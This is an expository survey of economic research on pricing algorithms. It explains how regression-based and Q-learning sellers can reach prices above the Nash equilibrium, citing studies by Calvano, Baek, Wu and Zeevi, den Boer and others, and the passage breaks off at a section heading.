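The line that best fits each firm's data has a slope of −0.8 and passes through sales of 1.429 at a price of 1.786. That price is also the most profitable on the line, so both firms charge it in period 4. Both sell 1.429 units, as the line predicts, so they stay at 1.786 permanently. Each earns 2.551, compared with 2.441 at the Nash price of 1.5625. The true slope is −1, and a firm that knew this would cut its price to 1.607.

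The estimate is wrong because the opening prices tended to move together. A price rise of 1 by either firm went with an average rise of 0.5 by the other, so λ was 0.5. If the opening prices had instead centred on 1.389 and tended to move in opposite directions, with λ at −0.5, both firms would have stayed at 1.389, below the Nash price.

### Prices that can persist

In 1975 the economist Alan Kirman studied two firms that don't realise their sales depend on each other's choices. They keep re-estimating demand and doing whatever looks most profitable. *The Long Run Outcomes and Global Dynamics of a Duopoly Game* (Bischi, Chiarella and Kopel, 2004) summarises his finding that the firms' beliefs can lead them away from the true equilibrium, and that where they end up can depend on where they started. Bischi and colleagues found a similar dependence on starting points when firms choose quantities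 and misjudge the size of demand.

*Learning Cycles in Bertrand Competition with Differentiated Commodities and Competing Learning Rules* (Anufriev, Kopányi and Tuinstra, 2013) extends some of Kirman's results to any number of firms and to curved demand. The firms move towards a self-sustaining equilibrium, in which each firm's demand at its current price equals the demand it expects. The duopoly above is in such an equilibrium from period 4. The paper also studies firms that know the slope of their profit at the current price and move in the profitable direction. If these firms settle, they settle at the Nash price, because a firm that knows the correct slope can tell whether a small price cut would raise its profit.

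How much a firm needs to know to avoid getting stuck is the subject of work by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*. They studied two sellers who each estimate a demand line from their own prices and sales. *Competitive Demand Learning* (2020) lists which knowledge leads to which outcome, and the duopoly illustrates all three cases:

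- **The sellers know the slope.** Each knows that the slope is −1 and estimates only the intercept, which comes out as 2.5 + 0.4r. The best price along this line is 1.25 + 0.2r, the true best response, so prices converge to the Nash equilibrium.
- **The sellers know the intercept.** Each knows the figure 2.5 and estimates only the slope. When both charge p, each sells 2.5 − 0.6p, so each estimates a slope of −0.6 and charges 2.083. Prices converge to the monopoly price.
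- **The sellers know neither.** Many prices can persist, and the outcome depends on the starting conditions.

Knowing the intercept leads to the monopoly price. The intercept, 2.5, is what a firm sells when both prices are zero. A line from there to a point at which both firms charge p shows how a firm's sales change when the two prices move together, so its slope has the same bias as when λ is 1.

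When the sellers know neither parameter, a common price p can persist in the duopoly if their past prices have

λ = 4(p − 1.5625)/p.

With equally wide price swings, λ lies between −1 and 1, so every price from 1.25 to 2.083 can persist. Cooper and colleagues also showed that sellers can earn more at such a resting point than at the Nash equilibrium. However, they established which prices can persist by choosing a target price and constructing a short history that leads to it, much like the three periods above. Their proof does not establish which price the firms would reach from a history that nobody designed.

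### Experiments followed by pure exploitation

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, by Jackie Baek, Vivek Farias and Farrell Wu, addresses that question. Each firm first explores by drawing prices at random around some average, independently of its rivals. It then stops experimenting, and in every later period it fits a line to its whole history of prices and sales and charges the price that is best according to that line.

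The exploration phase can represent any initial data, such as records from when a manager set prices by hand. It can also represent prior beliefs about demand, because a firm that starts with a suitable belief and updates it by Bayes' rule sets the same prices as one that starts with real data.

The experiments are independent, so λ starts at zero and the first estimated slope is correct. Then λ rises because the firms react to their first estimates in the same direction.

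Suppose that both duopolists explore for 100 periods, setting prices with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05. For simplicity, assume that demand has no noise and that the firms' experiments turn out exactly uncorrelated. When exploitation begins, each firm correctly calculates that its best response to a rival's price of 1.2 is 1.49. Both immediately raise their prices to 1.49, so their data now contain a large price rise that they made together.

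| Exploitation period | λ in the data so far | Estimated slope | Price both firms charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.00 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.90 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 0.48 | −0.81 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 0.66 | −0.74 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 0.77 | −0.69 | 1.89 |
| 6 | 0.84 | −0.67 | 1.94 |

A single joint move raises λ to 0.25 because the move is nearly six times as large as a typical experiment, and a regression gives the most weight to the prices furthest from the average. Customers now look less sensitive to price, so both firms raise their prices again, which increases λ further. In the long run the price approaches 2.08.

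#### Why the correlation persists

To follow these dynamics in general, Baek and colleagues let the number of exploration and exploitation periods grow in proportion to each other. The random variation averages out, and prices follow a deterministic path. It depends on each firm's average past price, m, and on the accumulated variances and covariances of past prices. In the duopoly, firm A charges

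p_A = [2.5 + 0.4m_B − 0.4λ_A m_A] / [2(1 − 0.4λ_A)],

where λ_A is the accumulated covariance divided by the accumulated variance of A's own prices. If λ_A is zero, the formula reduces to 1.25 + 0.2m_B, the best response to B's average past price. If both firms behaved this way forever, they would reach the Nash price. Each new period adds roughly (p_A − m_A)(p_B − m_B) to the covariance, a positive number whenever both firms are above their past averages or both are below.

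The main step of the proof shows that if both firms start on the same side of their past average prices, they stay there. Suppose both are charging less than their averages, and A is about to be the first to cross. At the moment of crossing, A charges exactly its average past price, so its latest data can change only the intercept of its estimated line, not the slope. The intercept follows B's average price, which is falling because B is still charging less than its own average. A's line therefore shifts down, so A's price cannot rise above its average. The same argument works in reverse when both firms are charging more than their averages.

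The covariance therefore never becomes negative, and each firm charges at least its best response to the rival's average past price. That rules out a long-run price below the Nash level.

#### Which starting prices lead above Nash

The theorem covers two regions of starting prices, which Baek and colleagues call best-response cones. In the upper cone, every firm's average exploration price is above its best response to its rivals' average, and in the lower cone, it is below. If A explores around 1.8 and B around 2.0, both are above their best responses of 1.65 and 1.61, so the pair is in the upper cone and prices stay above the Nash level throughout the exploitation phase. If they explore around 1.4 and 1.5, they are in the lower cone, and their prices rise above the Nash level after some time. Averages of 1.4 and 1.8 are in neither cone, because A's average is below its best response and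 B's is above.

In a duopoly, the two cones cover more than a quarter of all possible pairs of exploration averages, whatever the demand parameters. Firms are more likely to start in a cone if they experiment at similar prices. If both firms draw their averages at random from the same price range, and this range includes the Nash price, the chance that they start in a cone is at least 40%. With more firms, the chance is higher if the others' averages lie between those of the first two.

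The cones give a sufficient condition for prices above the Nash level, and numerical solutions show that a larger region also leads to such prices. For ten firms in a market with a Nash price of 0.667 and a monopoly price of 1, Baek and colleagues varied the range within which all ten explored. The average final price was above the Nash price for 78.6% of these ranges. Across all ranges, this average was between 0.652 and 1.000, with a mean of 0.758, so the outcomes below the Nash price were close to it.

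Baek and colleagues also prove that two firms end up inside one of the cones or on its edge, wherever they start. They suggest that if the firms explored again around their final prices, the next round would raise their prices above the Nash price. This follows if the first round ends strictly inside a cone, but the theorem does not cover firms that stop on an edge.

#### When both firms start at the same average

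If all firms explore around the same average price, with equally wide swings, there is a simple formula for the final price. It holds in the limit of a very long exploitation phase and very small experiments. In the duopoly it gives:

| Average price during exploration | Final price |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.083 (monopoly) |
| 1.5625 (Nash) | 1.5625 |
| 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2.3 | 2.083 (monopoly) |

The earlier condition for a price to persist explains this pattern, since a price of 1.8 requires a λ of 0.53. After exploring around 1.8, the firms cut their prices together to 1.61, the best response, and λ begins to rise. Tiny experiments leave very little independent variation in the data, so λ reaches 0.53 before the average price has moved noticeably. Both firms then return to 1.8 and stop learning.

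A price of 1.2 would require a λ of −1.21, and joint movements only raise λ. Firms that explored around that price therefore raise their prices until they reach the monopoly price, where λ is 1. A price of 2.3 would require a λ of 1.28, which is impossible when both firms' prices vary equally, so firms that explored around 2.3 also end up at the monopoly price. Two firms that start with low prices can end up charging more than two firms that start at 1.8.

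Larger experiments weaken the effect because they add more independent variation to the data. Chance also affects the outcome when firms explore near the Nash price. Baek and colleagues ran 2,500 simulations of two firms in the market with a Nash price of 0.667 and a monopoly price of 1. The firms explored around 0.66 for 100 periods and then exploited for 9,900. About a quarter of the runs stayed near the Nash price, while the rest ended close to the monopoly price.

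### A simulation of Boston rents

The theorem assumes identical firms and linear demand. To test whether the result depends on these assumptions, Baek and colleagues simulated a rental market in the Boston area with 801 representative homes and 920 representative households. They took the form of demand from Calder-Wang and Kim, in which households differ in how sensitive they are to rent and what they want from a home. Each home was a separate firm that fitted a simple demand curve to its own rents and ignored the rents of other homes.

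Baek and colleagues chose each home's costs to make the observed rents the Nash equilibrium. For the middle half of the homes, the rent that would maximise joint profit was between 23.6% and 26.3% higher than the Nash rent. Exploration lasted 50 periods, followed by 450 periods of exploitation. The centre of the experimental rents ranged from 20% below the Nash rents to 30% above them.

The median rent ended above the Nash level for most of these starting points. Even the home at the 10th percentile ended above it, except when exploration centred near the Nash rents. As in the duopoly, rents rose towards the monopoly level as exploration moved further from the Nash level in either direction, and they rose more steeply when exploration was below that level than above it. The effect was weaker when homes explored at very different rents relative to their Nash levels, or when each home varied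 its own rent more widely.

Rents also rose quickly. In runs that explored around rents 20% above or below the Nash level, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of rent were all above the Nash level after five exploitation periods. Most of the increase came within 50 periods. An exploration phase of 10 periods was enough to produce this result, so it does not depend on the very long histories in the proof.

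These simulations show that the mechanism works with hundreds of unequal sellers, but not that it has raised rents in Boston, because the calibration assumes that the observed rents were competitive. Also, rent-setting software may use other landlords' data, which the simulated sellers do not.

### Experiments that fade gradually

A firm can make its experiments gradually smaller instead of stopping them on a particular date. This is close to the best policy for a seller without rivals. The seller should let the accumulated variation in its prices grow in proportion to the square root of time, so that it keeps learning while spending less and less on experiments.

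Wu and Zeevi analyse what happens when several oblivious sellers follow policies of this kind. Each period, every seller adds an independent random amount to the price that looks best. Even without rivals, if a seller's price variation adds up to a finite total, random fluctuations in demand can leave a permanent error in the seller's estimate of the demand slope. The accumulated variation has to grow slightly faster than the logarithm of time for this error to vanish. Experiments whose variance falls like 1/√n, where n is the number of periods so far, easily meet this requirement.

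This removes the error from noisy demand but not the bias from the omitted price. The random experiments are independent, but the prices they are added to drift as the sellers learn, and these drifts can be correlated. If the experiments fade, they may not add enough independent variation to outweigh the drift, in which case λ can settle at almost any value or never settle.

Wu and Zeevi prove that each seller's average price still converges, but to a limit that depends on chance. For two sellers whose values of λ settle, the long-run average prices q₁ and q₂ satisfy

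(2 − 0.4λ₁)q₁ = 2.5 + 0.4q₂ and (2 − 0.4λ₂)q₂ = 2.5 + 0.4q₁.

These two equations have four unknowns, so the market alone does not determine the prices. Cooper and colleagues found the same equations for sellers without noise or experiments. Fading experiments therefore do not solve the problem, although the prices now depend on chance rather than on constructed histories.

In simulations of 80,000 periods, two sellers whose experiments faded on the same schedule usually ended with similar average prices, and most runs finished above the Nash level. When one seller's experiments faded much more slowly than the other's, average prices clustered tightly around the Nash level and no run came near the monopoly outcome. Wu and Zeevi conclude that near-monopoly prices depend on a symmetry between sellers that is unlikely to arise without coordination.

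### Why sellers are pushed to experiment more

A seller whose prices vary more than its rival's has a smaller bias. If A's accumulated variance is 100 times B's, λ_A cannot exceed 0.1 in absolute value, while λ_B could be as large as 10. As this ratio grows without bound, λ_A goes to zero. A then learns its true slope and charges the best response to B's average price, even though its model omits B.

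Wu and Zeevi measure the consequences with regret, the total profit that a seller loses by not best responding to its rivals' actual prices. The regret of the seller with the dominant variance grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per period falls to zero. The other sellers generally keep losing a fixed amount per period, unless their biases cancel.

Each seller would therefore rather have the most variable prices than be dominated by a rival. If they all respond by experimenting more, they push each other towards experiments that never shrink, a process Wu and Zeevi call a "spiral-up". They can't go further, because no seller could sustain ever larger price swings.

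With constant experiments, independent variation keeps accumulating and λ goes to zero for every seller. The price that looks best to each seller then converges to the Nash price. The proof requires the experiments to be strong relative to the effect of rivals' prices, but this condition is stricter than necessary. In 18 simulated markets that fell short of it by a factor of ten or more, the errors still shrank at the predicted rate. Wu and Zeevi also prove without this condition that the Nash point is locally stable, so prices return to it after a small disturbance to the sellers' data.

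The experiments behind this convergence reduce sellers' profit in every period. In the duopoly, a random change of z in a firm's price reduces its profit by z² on average, because profit peaks at the Nash price. If a firm always charges either 0.2 more or 0.2 less than its best price, it loses 0.04 per period. That is only 1.6% of its profit but a quarter of the difference between Nash and monopoly profit, so its profit-gain index is about −0.25.

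The argument for the spiral is plausible, but it does not fully explain how much sellers would choose to experiment. Regret does not measure profit. If both duopolists charge the monopoly price, each has a regret of 0.174 per period, since it could earn 2.778 instead of 2.604 by undercutting. Yet both earn more than they would after a spiral to the Nash price. Wu and Zeevi leave a model in which sellers choose their own exploration rates to future research. In Conjeaud's game for epsilon-greedy programs, firms choose these rates, and in one equilibrium neither firm explores.

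### Why it pays to model rivals

An informed seller, which includes its rivals' prices in its regression, can avoid the permanent cost of experiments. It needs only enough variation to separate the effect of its own price from that of its rivals' prices. Wu and Zeevi prove that informed sellers learn their true demand if their experiments fade slowly enough and at similar rates.

Wu and Zeevi then treat the choice of model as a game. They confirmed the payoffs in simulations of a duopoly with a slightly stronger effect of the rival's price, 0.6 instead of 0.4, where the Nash profit is 3.19:

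| Sellers | Variance of oblivious sellers' experiments | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both oblivious | 0.20 | 2.99 each |
| Both oblivious | 0.05 | 3.16 each |
| One oblivious, one informed | 0.10 | 3.09 for the oblivious seller, 3.19 for the informed one |
| Both informed | – | 3.19 each |

A seller earns more by modeling its rival, whatever the rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both sellers to model each other. This result extends to any number of sellers. A seller that ignored its rivals in the hope of higher prices would earn less.

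This conclusion depends on Wu and Zeevi's assumption that oblivious sellers experiment at a constant rate, as the spiral-up argument predicts. Their game leaves out the case in which two oblivious sellers let their experiments fade at the same rate, although most of the simulated pairs that did so ended above the Nash price. Information about rivals' prices is also free in the game. If collecting it costs more than the experiments it replaces, a seller may prefer to remain oblivious.

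#### Informed sellers who predict too well

The Nash outcome in a mixed market also depends on the informed seller predicting its rival's price only roughly, from the average of the rival's past prices. Wu and Zeevi consider an informed seller that knows exactly what its oblivious rival is about to charge, including the random part. In the original duopoly, the informed seller's best response rises by 0.2 when the rival's price rises by 1, so the oblivious seller's experiments now have a λ of 0.2. The oblivious seller estimates a slope of −0.92 instead of −1 and charges more than the Nash price. The informed seller then raises its price too.

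The oblivious seller ends at 1.630 and the informed one at 1.576. These are the Stackelberg prices, which would result if the oblivious seller deliberately moved first, knowing how its rival would respond. The informed seller gains the most. In the simulated market with an effect of 0.6, perfect prediction raised its profit from 3.19 to 3.41. No real seller could predict random experiments perfectly, but one that sees its rival's price and quickly adjusts its own could produce a similar result.

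Lin and Sarıtaç derived a stability condition under which two oblivious firms converge to the Nash equilibrium. According to Baek and colleagues, Lin and Sarıtaç also show that prices can end up above the Nash level if one firm's algorithm responds faster than the other's. The perfect predictor case suggests one possible reason, which is that the faster firm's reactions enter the data from which the slower firm learns.

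### Constant and falling ε

Most of these results concern sellers that make small random changes to their best price. Wu and Zeevi also simulated epsilon-greedy exploration in the original duopoly. With probability ε, a seller charged a random price between 0.5 and 2.5, and otherwise it charged the best price along its fitted demand line. The two regimes reappeared:

| Exploration | Outcome for two oblivious sellers |
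|---|---|
| Both sellers' ε falls quickly, at the same rate | Average prices spread across the range of possible resting points |
| One seller's ε falls much more slowly than the other's | Average prices cluster near the Nash point |
| Both sellers keep ε constant at 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 | The prices that look best converge to the Nash price |

In the first case, ε was about 0.5/n^0.85 in period n. Under this schedule, the experiments never stop, because their expected number grows without limit. But it produces only about 13 random prices per seller in 40,000 periods, compared with 4,000 at a constant ε of 0.1. With so few random prices, the joint drift of the sellers' greedy prices can dominate their data.

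Constant exploration also costs sellers more when they try random prices than when they make small changes, because a random price can be far from the best one. With ε = 0.1, each seller loses about 0.034 per period from its own random prices, a fifth of the difference between Nash and monopoly profit.

These sellers explore by the same rule as the plain epsilon-greedy program, but they fit one line to all prices and weight every past period equally. Learners with small constant steps can remain coupled even if ε never falls, whereas the proof for mean-based learners requires ε to fall. Whether ε should fall therefore depends on how the program uses its data between experiments.

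### Where the results conflict

Baek and colleagues conclude that firms that ignore their rivals can systematically end up charging more than the Nash price without any coordination, while Wu and Zeevi conclude that ignoring rivals does not reliably raise prices. Both study these oblivious firms with linear demand, independent experiments and regressions on the whole price history. Their main results differ because of what happens after the opening experiments.

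In the model of Baek and colleagues, independent variation stops accumulating when exploration ends, but joint movements keep adding covariance. With constant experimentation, independent variation grows in proportion to time and eventually outweighs any joint movement. Light and Wang, and Yang and colleagues, also let firms experiment throughout, so they needed correlated experiments or imitation to get prices above the Nash level. Wu and Zeevi describe the results of Baek and colleagues as complementary to their own analysis of sellers that explore too little.

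The more direct disagreement is about how fragile the high prices are. Wu and Zeevi consider them fragile because they disappear when one seller experiments much more than the other, while Baek and colleagues consider them robust because they survive differences in costs, demand and starting prices. But in the Boston simulations, every home had the same relative amount of experimentation and all experiments stopped at the same time, so the simulations did not test the kind of difference that brought prices down in Wu and Zeevi's simulations. A fairer test would let some landlords continue to experiment while others stopped.

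Even if firms resumed their experiments, old data could keep prices high for a long time. The two duopolists that explored around 1.2 for 100 periods accumulate a covariance of about 77 on their way to 2.08. Experiments with a standard deviation of 0.05 add only 0.0025 per period to the variance of each firm's prices. Halving the bias in the slope would take about 31,000 periods, and somewhat longer in practice, because falling prices would again move together. With a variance of 0.05, the smallest constant level in most of Wu and Zeevi's simulations, it would take about 1,600 periods. But a firm experimenting this much would typically charge 0.22 more or less than its best price, which is 14% of the Nash price. A firm that fitted its line only to recent sales could recover much sooner, since it would discard the periods in which both prices rose.

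## Simulations of pricing algorithms that remember past prices

A pricing program can punish a rival's price cut only if it remembers past prices. A program that keeps separate estimates for each combination of last period's prices can learn to charge a high price after both firms charged high prices, and a low price after a cut. High prices can then be an equilibrium of the repeated game, meaning that each firm's whole strategy is a best reply to the other's.

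### Strategies with a one-period memory

If each firm has only two prices, last period can have gone four ways, and a strategy names a price for each. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, checked all 256 pairs of such strategies. They found only three possible equilibria, each with both firms using the same strategy:

| Last period's prices | Always low | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
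|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | low | high | high |
| One high, one low | low | low | low |
| Both low | low | low | high |

Always charging the low price is an equilibrium for any discount factor δ. The other two strategies are equilibria only if firms care enough about the future. In the earlier two-price duopoly, a firm that undercuts a high-priced rival gains 0.163 in that period. Under grim trigger, it then loses 0.163 in every later period, so undercutting is unprofitable if δ exceeds 0.5.

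Under win-stay, lose-shift, both firms charge the low price for one period and then return to the high one. The loss is again 0.163, but it comes a period later than the gain, so the cut is always profitable and win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium in that duopoly. It can be an equilibrium in markets where low prices reduce profits more. In the market that den Boer and colleagues use, undercutting gains 0.030 and one period of low prices costs 0.115, so undercutting is unprofitable for any δ above about 0.27.

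Under grim trigger, a single random experiment with the low price leaves both firms at that price until they happen to try the high price in the same period. Under win-stay, lose-shift, they return to the high price two periods after the experiment.

### The experiment by Calvano and colleagues

The founding experiment for learners with memory is the 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues. Two firms with a unit cost of 1 face logit demand, and customers can also buy nothing. The Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93, at which each firm earns 51% more than at the Nash price. The firms choose among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97, so last period's prices can form 225 combinations, and each program must learn 3,375 estimates, one for each price after each combination. The estimates start at values that would be correct if the rival priced at random. The exploration rate falls exponentially,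 and the discount factor δ is 0.95.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of the step size α and the decay rate β. Nearly all sessions settled. In the middle of the parameter range, this took about 850,000 periods on average. The average profit-gain index Δ ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across combinations and was 0.85 at the setting they examined most closely (α = 0.15, β = 0.000004). The programs coordinated in many different ways. Both charged the same constant price in only 28% of sessions, and in another 37% they settled on two different constant prices.

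Calvano and colleagues tested whether the high prices depended on punishment by removing the programs' memory of past prices, which punishment requires. Without memory, the programs had profits only slightly above the Δ of about 0.12 that rounding up the Nash price would produce. However, removing memory also reduces the number of estimates from 3,375 to 15, so under the same schedule a program tries each one hundreds of times more often. It may price competitively because it has learned more, rather than because it cannot punish.

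A cleaner comparison keeps the memory but reduces δ, the weight the programs give to future profits. As δ fell from 0.95 to 0.35, Δ fell smoothly to 0.16, as one would expect if the prospect of future losses held prices up. Δ rose slightly when δ fell further, and Calvano and colleagues suspect this was because δ also affects how fast the estimates change.

#### Forcing a price cut

Once a session had settled, Calvano and colleagues made one program cut its price for a single period, then let both programs continue as they had learned. The other program cut its price in response, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut first earned lower discounted profits than if it had not.

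In sessions where both programs charged 1.78, each earned about 0.322 per period. The most profitable price cut, to about 1.60, would raise the profit of the program making it to 0.353 for one period. The rival then reduced its price to about 1.54 on average, and the program that had made the cut charged only slightly more. When both charge 1.54, each earns about 0.250, so the loss in that one period is more than twice the gain from the cut. Prices needed several more periods to recover.

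If the price cut was small, both programs reduced their prices further in the next period. Calvano and colleagues argue that this is consistent with punishment but not with a system that simply drifts back to its resting point. The punishments were also harsher at the parameter settings that produced higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

Calvano and colleagues also calculated each program's best reply to its rival's final strategy. In about half of the sessions, both programs were playing a best reply at the prices they charged. Δ averaged 0.854 in these sessions and 0.849 overall, so the high prices did not depend on mistakes. The other programs came close to a best reply, and on average a program could have earned only 0.2% more. Mistakes were more common after price combinations that did not normally occur, and the average loss across all 225 combinations was 1.8%.

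#### Changes to the market

High profits survived most changes to the market, although some reduced them considerably:

| Change | Average Δ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| Random changes in demand | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| Perfect substitutes | above 0.77 |
| 100 permitted prices | 0.70 |
| A firm that enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

The figures for three and four firms combine two effects. Additional firms increase the incentive to undercut, but they also enlarge the table of estimates, to more than 750,000 entries with four firms. When Calvano and colleagues gave three firms more time to explore, Δ rose to nearly 0.75. Random entry was the most disruptive change. Both programs were best responding in fewer than 10% of those sessions, and price cuts were often profitable.

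A program trained against one rival does much worse at first against another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners and switched off exploration, Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. Δ then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the time the original learning took. A firm could therefore do much of the slow learning in a simulator, but its program would still have to adapt to its actual competitor.

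### Firms that take turns

In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) studied firms that take turns setting prices. Each firm keeps its price for two periods, and its rival changes price in between. A firm can retaliate by reacting to its rival's current price, without remembering earlier ones, which keeps the table small. The firms sell identical products, so the one with the lower price serves all customers. Production costs nothing, and the monopoly price is 0.5.

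With seven permitted prices from 0 to 1, the firms ended in an equilibrium with a constant price and above-competitive profits in 667 of 1,000 runs. In 241 of these, they charged the monopoly price of 0.5. When one firm was forced to cut its price in those 241 runs, the firms undercut each other for a few periods until one of them jumped back to 0.5. The firm that had made the forced cut lost money overall.

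With 25 prices, the firms almost never reached an equilibrium. Instead they undercut each other in small steps until one firm raised its price sharply and the cycle began again, a pattern economists call an Edgeworth cycle. The same firm always gave up its sales to restart the cycle, and it generally earned much less than its rival. Average prices were still above the competitive benchmark, but these runs fit the narrow definition of collusion less well because only the rival was best responding. The firm that restarted the cycle could have gained by changing its strategy.

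### A proof for two copies of one program

Programs with memory often reach high prices in simulations, but the simulations don't explain how programs that start by undercutting each other get there. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) prove that epsilon-greedy Q-learners with a one-period memory can move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift. Their proof is for self-play, in which both players choose their actions from the same table of estimates.

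In the sharing game with g = 1.8, two cooperators earn 3.6 each and two defectors earn 2 each. With a discount factor of 0.6, permanent cooperation is worth 3.6/(1 − 0.6) = 9 to each player and permanent defection is worth 5. Suppose the players never experiment and their estimates initially favour defection in every state.

1. **Always defect.** Both players defect in every period, so they update only their estimate for defecting after mutual defection. It falls towards 5. If the estimate for cooperating in that state started above 5, it eventually becomes the higher of the two.
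2. **Lose-shift.** The players now cooperate after mutual defection, but they still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation moves towards 6.5, which is what this alternation is worth when it begins with defection. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation started above 6.5, it eventually becomes the higher one.
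3. **Win-stay, lose-shift.** The players now continue to cooperate. Their estimate for doing so rises towards 9, and they never switch back.

The starting estimates for cooperating must therefore be high compared with what the players earn before they try it. The theorem also requires the starting estimate to be below 6.5 for cooperating after mutual defection and below 9 for cooperating after mutual cooperation.

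These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. Against a rival that chooses at random, the correct estimates are 7.05 for cooperation and 7.25 for defection in every state. These estimates violate the limit of 6.5, but with α = 0.1, two copies that start with them still go through the same three stages and cooperate permanently from period 10. Calvano and colleagues also start their programs with the values that are correct against a random rival.

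Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to players that keep experimenting. If the learning steps are small, a few random actions change the estimates too little to divert the players from this path. The formal result guarantees only that, with a probability as close to 1 as desired, the players reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the intermediate strategy, lose-shift, in a time proportional to 1/α. Under lose-shift, they cooperate only every other period. In simulations of 2,000 periods, cooperation was likely when both α and ε were small and disappeared at ε = 0.2.

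The theorem applies only where win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium, which excludes the earlier two-price duopoly. Self-play is a more serious restriction, and Bertrand and colleagues call it the major limitation of their analysis. Without experiments, two players that share a table and start from mutual defection always choose the same action, so they never learn what happens when one undercuts the other. Their strategy prescribes defection after a one-sided cut only because the starting values favoured it. Competing firms have separate tables, which can diverge once the firms' experiences differ.

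### Separate learners and random fluctuations

In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2022) gave each player in the prisoner's dilemma its own Q-table. The players use a constant ε and a slight variant of Q-learning that accounts for each player's own future exploration when valuing the next state.

To separate the effect of the learning rule from the effect of chance, Barfuss and Meylahn had the players average over a batch of experiences before each update. An infinitely large batch removes all randomness except in the starting values. With such batches, players with random starting values reached win-stay, lose-shift at most 40–50% of the time, even with small α and ε. With finite batches, which leave some randomness in the updates, the share rose above 80%.

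In the simulations, the share of runs in which players always defected or used grim trigger rose at first and then declined, while the share in win-stay, lose-shift kept growing. This is probably because chance dislodges players from the first two strategies more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift. Xu and Zhao found the opposite effect among memoryless learners, whose rare experiments eventually led them to the Nash price and kept them there. Players with memory have a cooperative strategy that can recover from an experiment.

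Cooperation took a long time to develop in these simulations too. Ordinary learners, which update after every period, needed about a million periods, and learners that used batches needed about 100,000.

Possnig (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, studies a different family of programs, called actor-critic learners. They store a strategy separately from their estimates of each action's value, and gradually move the strategy towards the action with the highest estimate. They choose from a continuous range and experiment by adding small random changes to their strategies, so his results do not cover the epsilon-greedy rule. He proves that their long-run strategies are equilibria that are also stable resting points of a differential equation. If a small disturbance would push the learners away from an equilibrium, they do not end there.

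What the programs observe determines which equilibria are stable. Possnig applies his result to firms that choose quantities. If they observe only last period's price, they can learn the one-period Nash quantities, as long as the profit function meets a certain condition. He then constructs a richer signal with two states. The firms can learn to produce little in one state and punish each other with high output in the other. With some such signals, they never learn the Nash quantities, even in markets where they would learn them from the price alone.

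### Collusion or a failure to learn

The main objection to these simulations is that the programs may charge high prices because they have learned badly, not because they have learned that price cuts bring punishment. Abada and Lambin raised this objection in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023). According to den Boer and colleagues, Abada and Lambin attribute some of the high prices to insufficient exploration and criticise the use of one-period price cuts as a test.

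Den Boer and colleagues develop the objection with a two-price version of Calvano and colleagues' market. With β = 0.0001, 41% of their runs ended with both firms using win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4% ended in grim trigger, and 3.6% ended in always charging the low price. The remaining 53% ended in pairs of strategies that were not equilibria, although prices may still have been high.

This figure is consistent with the finding that half of the original sessions ended in equilibrium, because it comes from a stricter test. Den Boer and colleagues require a best response after every combination of prices, including combinations that no longer occur. The original programs almost never passed that test either. A firm deciding whether to replace its program would care more about the prices that do occur, and at those prices the original programs were close to optimal.

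#### Why learning takes so long

The two-price version also shows why the programs learn slowly. A rival that chooses mostly at random cannot reward or punish other programs, so the best strategy is to charge the low price every time. Win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only once ε falls below 0.29, which takes 12,308 periods at β = 0.0001.

By then most programs have learned always to charge the low price. To learn that high prices are profitable when both charge them, both programs must randomly choose the high price in the same period, which happens with probability ε²/4. This probability is about 2% when win-stay, lose-shift first becomes possible, but less than 0.01% by period 40,000. One such period is usually not enough, because a program that charges the high price alone earns little and lowers its estimate of that price's value again.

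Reducing exploration faster brings the high-price equilibrium forward but leaves less time to find it:

| β | Periods until win-stay, lose-shift is possible | Runs ending in it or in grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1,230,860 | 55% |
| 0.00001 | 123,086 | 54% |
| 0.0001 | 12,309 | 46% |
| 0.001 | 1,231 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 123 | 1% |

These delays matter because the programs are supposed to maximise discounted profit. With δ = 0.95, more than 99% of the value of a constant stream of profits comes from the first hundred periods, when programs like those of Calvano and colleagues still choose almost entirely at random. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* therefore concludes that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria "only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". A firm could reply that δ is just a setting in the program and that the firm itself is much more patient,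 but it would still bear the cost of the random prices in the meantime.

#### What a forced price cut can show

Den Boer and colleagues also argue that strategies without any punishment can produce the same price pattern after a forced cut. Outdated estimates are one possible cause. Early in the original experiment, when rivals choose prices at random, the best price is 1.58 regardless of the previous period's prices. A forced cut takes both programs to a combination of prices they have seldom seen since, so their estimates there may still reflect that early phase. Both would then charge about 1.58 before returning to their earlier prices.

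This explanation fits the original results, in which the rival's response averaged about 1.54 whatever the size of the cut, and both programs reduced their prices further after a small cut. It would also weaken the argument that only a punishment could explain the further reductions. However, nobody has shown that leftover estimates explain most sessions, and a price cut is unprofitable for the firm that makes it, whatever the reason for the rival's response. The best-reply calculations are stronger evidence than the price pattern because they compare each program with every strategy it could have used.

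#### The reply by Calvano and colleagues

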